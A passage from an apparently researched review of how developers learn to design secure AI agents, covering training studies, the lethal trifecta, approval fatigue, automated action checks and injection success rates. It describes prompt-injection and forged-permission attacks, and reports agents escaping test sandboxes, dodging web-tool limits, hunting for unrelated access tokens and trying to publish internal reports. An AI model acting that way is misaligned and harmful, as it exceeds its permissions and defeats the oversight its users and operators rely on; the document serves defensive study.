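The students' written answers also changed. Beforehand, seven said they would rely on other people's judgment when approving new software, such as by checking its source or reviews, and only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Afterwards, six said that reviewing a skill means checking how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs. Ten said the scanner provided details that their own inspection had not, such as exact line numbers or risks they had missed. One student had not realised that the setting `persistence: true` would keep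 the agent running in the background.

None of this shows that the students made better decisions. Wen and colleagues did not collect the worksheets as data, so they can't compare first and final verdicts or count how many were right. Half the students did not provide both surveys. The study also had no control group, and the researchers can't separate the effects of the scanner, the instructor's guidance and the students' existing habits. Students will naturally feel more able to apply a workflow just after an instructor has led them through it.

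The exercise was also easier than a real decision. All three skills were risky and all three had a sensible fix, so a student could have answered "require changes" every time without understanding why. Each skill had one risky authority, so students got little practice at spotting a dangerous combination. The rubric reminder could easily be used to practice this. If outsiders can edit the assignment brief, they can plant text that the agent then saves among its own instructions, which they can't do if only the teacher can edit it. Four students asked for harder or more varied examples, and the researchers plan a larger study that collects worksheets and tests students on skills they haven't seen.

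### Why confidence is a poor measure

Before the class, six of the 11 respondents felt able to decide what should happen before someone installs a skill, though only one had mentioned reading the instructions. Wen and colleagues link this to optimism bias, which here means people overestimating their own security awareness.

The study they cite for this is weaker than the term suggests. Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?*, surveyed 194 industrial developers about three common weaknesses in their own programming language. Developers claimed to understand the consequences of a weakness in 71% of answers, but to recognise code containing it in only 49%. The researchers inferred from the rise in security incidents that developers overestimated their awareness. But incidents can rise for many other reasons, and the researchers did not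 test anyone's skill.

Experiments give better reasons to distrust developers' confidence. Bappy and colleagues cite one in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes research on password storage in which developers who understood the security concepts did not always write secure code.

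Evidence for security games often has the same weakness as the University of Washington surveys. *CyberSecurity Challenges for Software Developer Awareness Training in Industrial Environments* (2021) evaluates capture-the-flag training by asking participants whether they learned new techniques and feel prepared to handle security problems at work. Their answers can help an organiser improve the event, but can't show whether someone who has beaten GitHub's ProdBot or OWASP's FinBot would design a safer agent.

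We learn little even from a randomised experiment if it relies on self-ratings. For *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, Frazier and Damevski (2026) gave 71 students either a textbook example of a flaw or their own project code with a flaw inserted by a language model. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the six questions about learning, and the students who saw their own code gave higher ratings on only two. They reported less confusion, but that was the only significant difference among 12 questions, so it could easily be chance. Most average ratings for learning were above 4 out of 5 in both groups, which left little room for improvement. Familiar examples may still help, but a teacher of agent design shouldn't assume they are enough.

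### Training that reduced flaws in code

In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) examined programs that twelve developers wrote with GPT-5.2 before and after security training. The developers built features for managing user accounts, with a different set of tasks each time, and the researchers varied which set came first. The training explained where in a system each protection belongs. It also gave developers a prompt structure that required them to state who may access what and which security assumptions the code must meet.

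Two of the researchers reviewed all 24 programs and gave each a score:

S = 4C + 3H + 2M + L

C, H, M and L are the numbers of critical, high, medium and low-severity weaknesses, so a lower score is better. The average score fell from 36.00 to 22.25. Total weaknesses fell from 162 to 111, and critical ones from 24 to 5. Nine developers improved, two stayed the same and one got worse, a pattern that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0059).

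The improvement is encouragingly large, but training may not explain all of it. Everyone took the training between the first and second runs, and no comparison group did the work twice without it, so practice may have helped. The reviewers also had a stake in the result, as Kharma and colleagues acknowledge.

The prompt structure may have caused much of the 31.5% fall in total weaknesses, whether or not the developers learned anything. A fixed paragraph of security requirements achieved a similar fall in the experiment with generated web applications. The studies counted different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, a company could try the paragraph first, because it takes almost no effort to add.

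Some of the gains are relevant to agents. Weaknesses in controlling who could access which records fell from 30 to 14, and the developer of an agent also has to decide whose data it may read. But a missing access check is a fault in one program, and an agent can leak data even when every access check works. Training also left some weaknesses unchanged. For example, those in how the programs handled sessions and browser requests stayed at eight. Kharma and colleagues think such problems often depend on a framework's defaults, and they don't see training as a substitute for secure defaults or expert review.

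Companies that sell training report larger effects, but with weaker evidence. Secure Code Warrior's *Trust Score Reveals the Value of Secure by Design Upskilling Initiatives* credits training with reducing vulnerabilities by 22% to 84%, based on data from 26% of the company's customers. Those customers may also be improving their security in other ways, so these figures can't show how much the training contributed.

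### Warnings inside the programming tool

The strongest controlled result comes from a study of warnings shown to developers as they worked. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned Python programmers to an ordinary encryption library or a modified one. If programmers using the modified library ran working but insecure code, they saw a warning that identified the weak choice and the line it was on, and explained the danger. The warning also included secure code to use instead and a way to turn the warning off. The analysis covered 53 people, who averaged almost 16 years of software development experience.

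Developers using the modified library fixed their code in 8 of the 11 tasks that triggered a warning. With the ordinary library, developers produced a secure solution in only 1 of 22 comparable tasks. Among all working solutions, 50.7% were secure with the modified library and 26.9% with the ordinary one. This gap is smaller partly because the warnings covered only some of the possible mistakes.

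Many people left the experiment early, including 90 of the 115 who started with the modified library and 34 of the 62 who started with the ordinary one. Only five of those 90 had seen a warning, so the warnings probably didn't drive many people away. But the groups of developers who finished may have differed in ways other than which library they used.

It would be harder to change developers' decisions with a warning about an agent's tools. The encryption warnings were never false alarms, since a weak algorithm is weak whatever the developer's reason for choosing it, and developers could fix the problem by changing a line or two. Scanners for agents do raise false alarms, and removing a tool may take away a feature that customers want. Developers would also see warnings about agents repeatedly, but Gorski and colleagues tested only the first encounter and left the effects of repetition to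 later work.

Developers may also learn from such feedback. In *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024), junior developers used a tool that finds flaws and then retried the original tasks without it. They improved more than a comparison group. But they may have remembered the answers, so the result doesn't show that they would recognise the same flaw elsewhere.

A reminder can help even if it identifies no particular flaw. *Less is More* (2022) reports that developers reviewing code found more vulnerabilities when told to look for security problems. Adding a checklist did not help further, even when it was tailored to the code. This suggests keeping reminders short. The finding is weaker evidence about the Agents Rule of Two, which sets a limit for the whole design rather than listing faults to find in code.

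None of these experiments shows how long an improvement lasts. The developers in Kharma and colleagues' study wrote only one program after training, and Gorski and colleagues did not retest theirs months later.

### What better teaching would include

Learners could compare designs that differ in a single capability, which would make them work out whether that capability matters. The support agent before and after its web lookup is one such pair. A course could use others like these:

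| First version | Change | Does the change complete a dangerous combination? |
|---|---|---|
| A recruitment agent reads applications and private interview notes, then shows a recruiter a summary | It can also email anyone without approval | Yes. An applicant could plant instructions to send out the notes |
| A reporting agent reads private sales records and can email anyone | It also reads public product reviews | Yes. A reviewer could plant instructions to send out the records |
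| The same reporting agent, without the reviews | It gains a calculator with no access to files or the network | No. The calculator brings in no outside text |
| The original recruitment agent | It can also read last year's interview notes | No. But a later change that lets it send email would now expose more |

The last two pairs are important because a learner who rejects every change would get them wrong. Learners should also describe the path from the planted text to the harm, since they could guess a yes-or-no answer.

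The final test should use kinds of agent that the course hasn't covered. Someone who has practised on recruitment and reporting agents might have to judge one that repairs code or pays invoices. If the test only changes the names in a familiar example, learners can pass by remembering the answer.

Feedback should come soon after the learner makes a choice. The University of Washington class ordered this well, since students gave a first verdict before seeing the scanner's finding. At work, feedback could appear when a developer adds a tool. *FluentCrypto* (2021) mentions a survey of 25 professional developers who valued clear warnings that fit the context and show the location in the code. For the support agent, a message could show the path that the web lookup opens and suggest a safer design.

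### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would have to measure the agents people build and separate the effect of a lesson from that of a warning. Researchers could take 200 developers who already build agents and randomly assign 50 to each of four groups:

| | No warnings | Warnings when adding a tool |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 50 developers | 50 developers |
| Lesson with paired designs | 50 developers | 50 developers |

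The group with neither would represent common practice. In *Training Developers to Code Securely*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024) surveyed 962 developers and found that most receive no training in secure coding.

Each developer would extend a working agent to meet several customer requests, choosing tools from a catalogue within a fixed time. The instructions would not mention security, so the trial would also test whether developers think of it unprompted. For some requests, adding the most obvious tool would complete a dangerous combination of tools, but every request would have a safe solution.

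The main outcome would be the percentage of submitted agents that do the job safely. An agent would count as safe if planted text could not make it leak private data or take a harmful action without independent approval. Two reviewers who didn't know which group a developer belonged to would trace each design for ways this could happen, assuming that the model obeys every planted instruction. Without that assumption, a bad design could look safe because the model happened to resist the test attacks. The agent would also have to work, so developers couldn't succeed just by removing its tools.

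The main comparison should take place three months after the lesson, using new requests. Developers in the warning groups would still see their warnings during this comparison. Everyone would then do a final task without warnings, which would show whether the developers in those groups had learned to notice the danger themselves.

The number of developers needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 40% of developers without the lesson submit a safe, working agent, and the lesson raises this to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed on each side is about:

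n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

In this design, 100 developers get the lesson and 100 don't, with the same split for warnings. It could detect an effect of this size from either the lesson or the warnings, as long as few people dropped out. Testing whether the two work better together would take many more people.

Recruitment would be difficult. Gorski and colleagues sent 38,533 email invitations to get 44 of their 53 unpaid participants. At that rate, recruiting 200 developers would take about 175,000 invitations. Paying participants or working with employers would be more realistic. An employer might have to assign whole teams to the same group so that colleagues don't pass on the lesson, which would increase the number of people needed.

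A second test could measure recognition separately. Each developer would judge ten dangerous and ten sound designs, and the researchers would calculate:

J = share of dangerous designs rejected − share of sound designs rejected

Someone who rejects everything scores J = 1 − 1 = 0, the same as someone who approves everything. A developer who rejects nine out of ten dangerous designs and six out of ten sound ones scores 0.3, while one who rejects eight dangerous designs and only one sound one scores 0.7. If the lesson raised J but did not lead to safer agents, the developers would be recognising dangerous designs without acting on that knowledge.

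Motivation might explain such a gap. To test this, researchers could add a group that earns a reward for safe designs but gets no lesson. *Security Incentivization* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a semester-long project, where eight student teams earned rewards for reducing security issues and six for general code quality.

Even a well-designed task can't fully reproduce a release deadline or a tool that another team controls. The researchers should also follow the participating companies for six months and compare how often each group releases a real agent with a dangerous combination and no adequate control.

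## Can useful agents keep to the rule, and does it cover real failures?

A lesson that changes developers' decisions does little good if it teaches the wrong rule. The lethal trifecta and Meta's Agents Rule of Two would be the wrong rules to teach if most useful agents have to break them, because developers would soon stop taking them seriously. They would also be the wrong rules if real failures have other causes.

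### Where the 98 percent figure comes from

The 98% figure for agents in the lethal trifecta comes from Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, an assessment published by the security vendor Adversa AI. In its launch announcement, Adversa AI went further and described 98% of the agents as "critically vulnerable out of the box". In June 2026, Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) attributed the figure to independent researchers. A month later, *98% of AI Agents Are Living in the Lethal Trifecta* (2026), published by the security company DTEX, applied it to nearly every agent running inside companies.

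The team assessed 100 well-known products, chosen to cover ten classes such as coding agents, browser agents and agents that run business processes. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains that AI models collected public documents about each product and scored it, while people reviewed doubtful results and approved the final list. The scores therefore rest on documents and earlier security research, not on new attacks against the products.

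An agent counted as having the trifecta if its default settings gave it all three properties, each defined broadly. For example, any content written by someone other than the operator counted as untrusted, and any channel for sending data outside counted as external communication. Only two of the 100 products, a general assistant and a data engineering agent, did not have all three.

The sample can't show how common the trifecta is among all agents in use. The team left out products that only chat, which are the least likely to have all three properties. It also assessed only finished products, not the narrower agents that companies build for themselves, such as one that sorts invoices. The report attributes the low risk of some conversational agents to the lack of one of the three properties, but in its own count every conversational agent has all three.

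The count also ignores safeguards. It includes an email agent that asks its user before sending anything, because that agent still has a channel for sending data. Meta's rule allows such an agent if the check is reliable, so the 98% figure doesn't mean that 98% of these products break the rule.

Developers taught simply to avoid the trifecta would have to reject almost every well-known agent on the market, which is a good reason not to teach that. Neelou and colleagues classed 11 of the 100 products as both capable and well defended. About half of the 11 came from established business platforms, which had access controls and audit systems before anyone added an agent. This suggests that a capable agent can be reasonably well contained, though usually by something outside the agent.

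### Containing an agent that has all three properties

McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, accepts that some valuable agents can avoid the combination. But he thinks that people mostly want an agent to read their data, understand material from outside and act on both, which puts it inside the trifecta. He calls this "the architectural cost of usefulness". His advice is to assume that an attacker will take control of the model and to limit what the attacker can do next. He recommends seven measures that a security team could introduce within six months:

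| Measure | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent in a sandbox | The files and programs it can reach | It can misuse the tools and passwords it needs for its job |
| Keep passwords in a separate program | Leaks of passwords through the model's context | It can direct a request, with the password attached, to an attacker's address |
| Use sealed tools that make fixed requests | Where each tool can connect | It can misuse the requests that the tool permits |
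| Restrict and monitor network traffic | Routes for sending data out | A strict list of destinations prevents open-ended research |
| Install ordinary security software on the agent's computer | Suspicious programs and file changes | A harmful command can look like normal work |
| Have a person approve irreversible actions and new tools | The worst actions, and growth in the agent's powers | People approve without reading if the agent asks too often |
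| Inspect what enters memory or passes between agents | The spread of planted text | The text can still do harm in the session where it arrives |

Some of these measures follow the rule. McKerchar says that a complete list of permitted destinations can take an agent out of the trifecta, but makes it less useful. A sealed tool does something similar for a single connection, because the agent can't choose where the request goes. McKerchar suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive connections, such as payment systems, and accepting weaker protection for the rest. This is more practical than classifying a whole agent as acceptable or unacceptable, but developers still need to recognise which connections are dangerous together.

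The same is true of his proposal for new tools. An agent that needs one would open a pull request describing it, and a person would review what the tool can reach before accepting it. In the support agent's case, a reviewer would check the web lookup before the agent could use it, but would still approve it if they considered only the lookup and forgot the customer records.

It is hard to measure how much containment helps. Neelou and colleagues estimate that a sandbox reduces the remaining risk of agents that run tools by a factor of about 2.6, and that stronger isolation reduces it by a factor of about 6. These estimates come from the team's own scoring system, so they reflect how the team weighs these controls and don't measure how many attacks the controls stop.

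### How often people catch a dangerous request

Meta's rule lets an agent have all three properties if a person supervises it, and many products do this by asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. A high approval rate is expected when most requests are harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people notice a harmful one.

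A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and they may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace these requests with an automated check. But the drop from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by either of these, because the testers had equally little to lose at the start. The drop fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing dozens.

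Many users also turn the requests off. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. Adversa AI accounts for this in its scoring by giving an approval system at most one point out of three if users can disable it in one step, however detailed its permissions are.

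People pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, because a user may prefer another way to write the program. Still, the difference supports asking for approval rarely and at points that matter, such as merging code or paying an invoice. McKerchar similarly recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and having people confirm rare, irreversible ones with a passkey or fingerprint, so that a compromised agent can't fake the approval.

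A developer who counts properties should therefore be careful with the exception for human approval. An agent that asks for approval of every command technically has a supervisor, but the evidence suggests that person will miss most dangerous requests.

### Software that approves an agent's actions

In 2026, coding agents began to replace the user's approval with software. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview in March and general availability in July. The company made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

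Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. The first scans web pages, files and other tool results before they reach the agent, and adds a warning to anything that looks like a planted instruction. The second is a separate model that allows or blocks each risky action. Reading files and editing code within the project don't go through this second check.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a web address for "validation". The second model doesn't receive the file, so the instruction can't mislead it. Its input shows only an attempt to send passwords to an outside address, which the user never requested.

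To limit delays and false alarms, this model works in two steps. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and the model then reasons more carefully about the flagged actions. In Anthropic's early tests, the second step reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The complete system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

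When the model missed a dangerous action, it had usually recognised the danger, such as overwriting shared code, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change may not want it to rewrite the project's history. Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully.

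Few people seem to review that carefully. In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Auto mode was better than the testers, and it didn't get worse as a session went on.

It is less clear whether such a check satisfies Meta's requirement for "another reliable means of validation". Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples designed to defeat it. After Anthropic strengthened the system, it still missed 7% of them, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one miss. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Automated approval is a good replacement for constantly asking users for approval, but for an agent that handles payroll or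 payments, the developer should still block the dangerous route outright.

### Whether better models will retire the rule

Meta meant its rule to last only until models could reliably resist prompt injection, which seemed far off in October 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* had just shown that determined attackers could defeat 12 published defences, and McKerchar notes that the paper's human testers beat all of them. Models in late 2026 resist such attacks much better.

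Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63% within 100 attempts.

An agent's environment also affects how well it resists attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, and Anthropic's safeguards lowered this only to 57.1%.

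Opus 5 did far better in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In another Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

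OpenAI's results are less reassuring for agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat, but on an average of 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that an agent processed. The second figure is the relevant one for developers whose agents read email.

None of the 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code succeeded, but this result also reflects the models more than auto mode. With no additional safeguards, an average of only 0.09% of attacks on the same Claude models succeeded. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded without a check on its actions and 5.83% with Auto-review. The testers had refined their attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the ones they tested, so the zero doesn't measure what a persistent attacker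 could do.

Even a very low attack success rate can be too high for an agent that strangers can reach with little effort. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who sends it to 100,000 inboxes can expect about 100 successes. That may be acceptable if the agent could at worst spoil a draft, but if it could send out a customer list, the developer still has reason to remove a capability.

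### Why false claims are harder to stop than hidden commands

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that part of the problem would remain even if models learned to ignore every hidden command. For example, someone might email an agent to request a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, but the claim may be false, and an agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore genuine approvals.

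They compare two situations that look identical to the agent. The approval is real in one, so the agent should pay, but an attacker has invented it in the other. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate payment with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so the agent can reduce one only by increasing the other.

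The proof applies only when the agent can't tell the two situations apart. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's records or ask the department head, it doesn't face the dilemma. The title of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper therefore overstates what they prove. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show how often agents will be unable to check, though they expect this to happen more as agents become more independent.

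Their experiments show that current models are easy to deceive in this way. They tested an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its user had asked only for a summary, so it should not have sent anything. A second copy of the model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply, and revised them after each failure. This worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission.

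The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacking model could read the assistant's instructions, which a real attacker often can't, and the tests used models older than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Even so, a model with a low attack success rate on ordinary injection tests may still be vulnerable to this type of attack.

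Training against injection didn't help in a related test. A version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist planted instructions sent unauthorised replies to 88.2% of emails with a false claim of authority, compared with 54.0% for the original model. Two programs built to detect injections did little better than chance at telling these emails from ordinary ones.

Restricting the agent's tools would have stopped the attacks on the email assistant. The user wanted only a summary, so the harness could have withheld the sending tool for that request, and a forged permission would have had no effect. This doesn't solve the travel refund case, where the agent is supposed to pay, but it justifies the rule even if models don't confuse data with instructions.

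### Failures without an attacker

Some of the most serious agent failures of 2026 involved nothing planted by an outsider. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes that disclosure and the company's review of its own tests. The review found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All these tests measured hacking ability, so the models were already trying to break into something.

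Anthropic found milder cases in other tests and in everyday internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company says that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the three break-ins. It withheld details that could expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems, so anyone applying Meta's rule to them has to work from general descriptions:

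| What happened | How the rule would probably treat the design | What could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Models in hacking tests reached real systems | Accept it, if the test was meant to be isolated and contained nothing private | A network boundary that the testers have tried to break |
| Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Accept it, if the agent had no private data or user accounts | Approval before it submits a form, or a copy of the site |
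| Claude used link shorteners to get around a limit | Reject it only if the agent could also reach something sensitive | A check on the final destination, outside the agent |
| Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload failed | Accept it, if the agent read only internal material | A block on public sharing sites |

The last case, from Anthropic's account of auto mode, involves the same kind of leak as the GitHub demonstration, but nobody had attacked the agent. Auto mode stopped the upload. Under Meta's rule, an agent may read private data and communicate freely if it never reads text from strangers. That removes the attacker, but the agent could still choose a bad way to finish its task.

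The hacking tests expose a different gap. Developers count the capabilities that an agent is supposed to have, and an agent in an isolated test has few. Once a model escapes, it can read text from the internet, enter sensitive systems and change them. Developers can't anticipate every system that an agent might break into, so the rule depends on how well the agent is contained.

A broader reading of the rule would catch some of these cases. If a government form counts as a sensitive system, an agent that browses the open web and can submit the form has all three properties. But to count the properties correctly, the developer would have to foresee the harm, as with the agent that posts on a company's social media account.

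Anthropic's engineers list four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is too eager to finish the task, it makes an honest mistake, someone has planted instructions, or it pursues a goal of its own. Meta's rule targets planted instructions. In one of Anthropic's internal examples of overeagerness, an agent that couldn't log in to a service searched through settings files for other access tokens, which could have been meant for a different task. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the one with the most similar name.

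A course could cover this gap by adding one question to the rule: what could this agent do with its access if nobody attacked it but it tried too hard to finish the task? Asking this about the invoice agent that planned to renew a subscription would lead developers to limit the new commitments it can make. It would also give them a reason to remove passwords the agent doesn't need, which helps against attackers too.

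Newer models seem less likely to overstep their limits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%.

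These rates come from situations designed to tempt the models, so they don't indicate how often an ordinary agent would misbehave. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests.

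### Attacks that don't need to fool the model

Attackers have also found easier routes into agents than prompt injection. Neelou and colleagues report that most confirmed real-world compromises came through connectors, software packages and other parts of the supply chain, while the elaborate injection attacks came mainly from researchers. McKerchar agrees that the best-known injections are demonstrations, but he cites a Google study that found malicious instructions on public web pages and a 32% rise in attempts between November 2025 and February 2026.

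Counting an agent's properties won't reveal that one of its packages is malicious. A package that runs its own code on the developer's computer can steal a password without going through the model, whether or not the agent reads text from strangers. The developer has to check where the package came from and run it where it can't reach valuable passwords or unapproved network addresses.

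## What does detection add to education once agents are in use?

Training developers can improve an agent's design before release. After that, the agent may gain tools or permissions, suppliers may change how its tools work, and untrained colleagues may build their own agents. Detection means finding these changes and agents during use. It can also show a company which mistakes its staff keep making.

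### How an approved agent becomes risky

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) defines "agentic authority drift" as a change in what a deployed agent can do or has permission to do. Drift can happen even if the model and code stay the same, and its causes include a new tool that can write data, broader credentials, lasting memory and fewer approvals. Suppose the staff who check the support agent's drafts get tired of approving them and let it send routine replies itself. The agent still reads the same records and customers' messages, but it can now send data out, which completes the lethal trifecta.

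Suppliers cause drift too. OpenAI warns that a connector that can only read today may gain a write action in an update. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examines updates that leave every old call to a tool valid. For example, if an email tool gained an optional field for attachments, the agent's existing tests would all pass, but the agent could now send files. In the paper's pilot, 20 of 228 pairs of successive MCP server releases, from six servers, contained changes that met its core criteria for asking the user again. A check for these changes would therefore interrupt developers fairly rarely, although somebody would also have to consider the 907 tools the releases added.

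Pinning a tool's version does not guarantee that its behavior will stay the same. *ProbeID* (2026) tested servers by repeating recorded requests over 22 days. When it reinstalled four of the servers at the exact versions recorded, three tools behaved differently.

The largest gap in education may be that many people who build agents never receive it. Microsoft has more than 500,000 enabled apps and agents inside the company, according to its slides (Microsoft, 2026). Employees in every function build agents there, many with tools that require no programming, so a course for software engineers would not reach many of them.

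### Finding agents and recording what they can do

A security team can't search or monitor agents it doesn't know about. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes finding, registering, testing and monitoring agents as steps that depend on one another. For instance, a team that monitors an agent without the earlier steps has no agreed identity for it and no record of its normal behaviour for comparison.

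Microsoft uses Agent 365 to build its agent inventory. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports that Agent 365 records each agent's owner, the platform it was built on, its status and its intended users. Microsoft says the record also covers the agent's permissions and its access to data and tools. Microsoft generally requires each agent to have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee. But its IT department doesn't enforce ownership for the simplest agents, and for some others it asks for the second owner only when the maker shares the agent.

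OpenAI recommends recording an agent's business purpose and the actions it can take as well. To find dangerous combinations, a team would also need to record who can write the text the agent reads. An entry of "customer database" doesn't show whether strangers can add text to it. The developer is usually the best person to supply that information, but needs some training to realise it matters.

A one-off inventory of an agent's connections would quickly go out of date and describe tools that no longer exist. *Exposed by Design* (2026) repeatedly scanned the internet for MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 193 of 464 confirmed servers (41.6%) were absent three days later. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that servers' latest versions had modified or dropped 54.6% of their initial tools.

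Teams can catch some changes to a tool by storing a hash of its definition, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the definition. *MCP-38* (2026) recommends this against an attacker who waits until a security team has approved a server, then rewrites a tool's description to include instructions for stealing data. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) measured an MCP registry over 89 days and found that rechecking mainly the tools that have changed before leaves gaps, so it recommends regularly rechecking every tool.

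A matching fingerprint still doesn't prove that the agent is safe. *KYA* (2026) proposes such a check for an agent's whole definition, but acknowledges that the check can't detect a model that behaves differently after an update, a tool that returns different data, or a change in the documents the agent searches. If a company lets customers edit a document that only staff could edit before, the agent's definition stays the same but the agent now reads untrusted content.

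### Searching for risky settings

In February, Microsoft (2026) described ten misconfigurations that it repeatedly sees in agents built with Copilot Studio, its product for making agents with little or no code. For each one, it published at least one query that a security team can run in Microsoft Defender to list the affected agents. Among other problems, the queries find agents that:

- answer anyone who has the link, without a login
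- use their maker's credentials, so that every user gets the maker's access
- send email to addresses that the model chooses
- contain passwords in plain text
- have no active owner.

A company can run these queries across all its Copilot Studio agents, including those whose makers never asked for a review. Microsoft doesn't report how common each problem is, how many cases the queries miss or how many teams fix the problems found. Its claim that these problems are common rests on its own experience.

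Most of the queries each look for a single risky setting, so the team has to combine their results to find a dangerous design. For example, it could find which agents that send email to addresses the model chooses also have an MCP tool connected to customer records. It would then have to check whether outsiders can write anything those agents read. This takes the same reasoning a developer learns for a design review.

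The search also depends on accurate records. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Copilot Studio failed to log when somebody removed an agent's login, turned off its conversation logging, shared it or published it. An attacker with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to the public and extracted its data without leaving a record of those changes. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October, but Datadog later found that the product only sometimes logged changes to logins and conversation logging. Microsoft's engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells software that monitors these logs, but it published its test procedure, so others can check its findings.

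Even a correctly recorded setting may not have the expected effect. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports a test in which Claude was set to require approval before it created an email draft. Claude's log then showed a request to create a draft marked as needing no approval. A team should therefore test its most important settings as well as read them.

### Watching agents and stopping them

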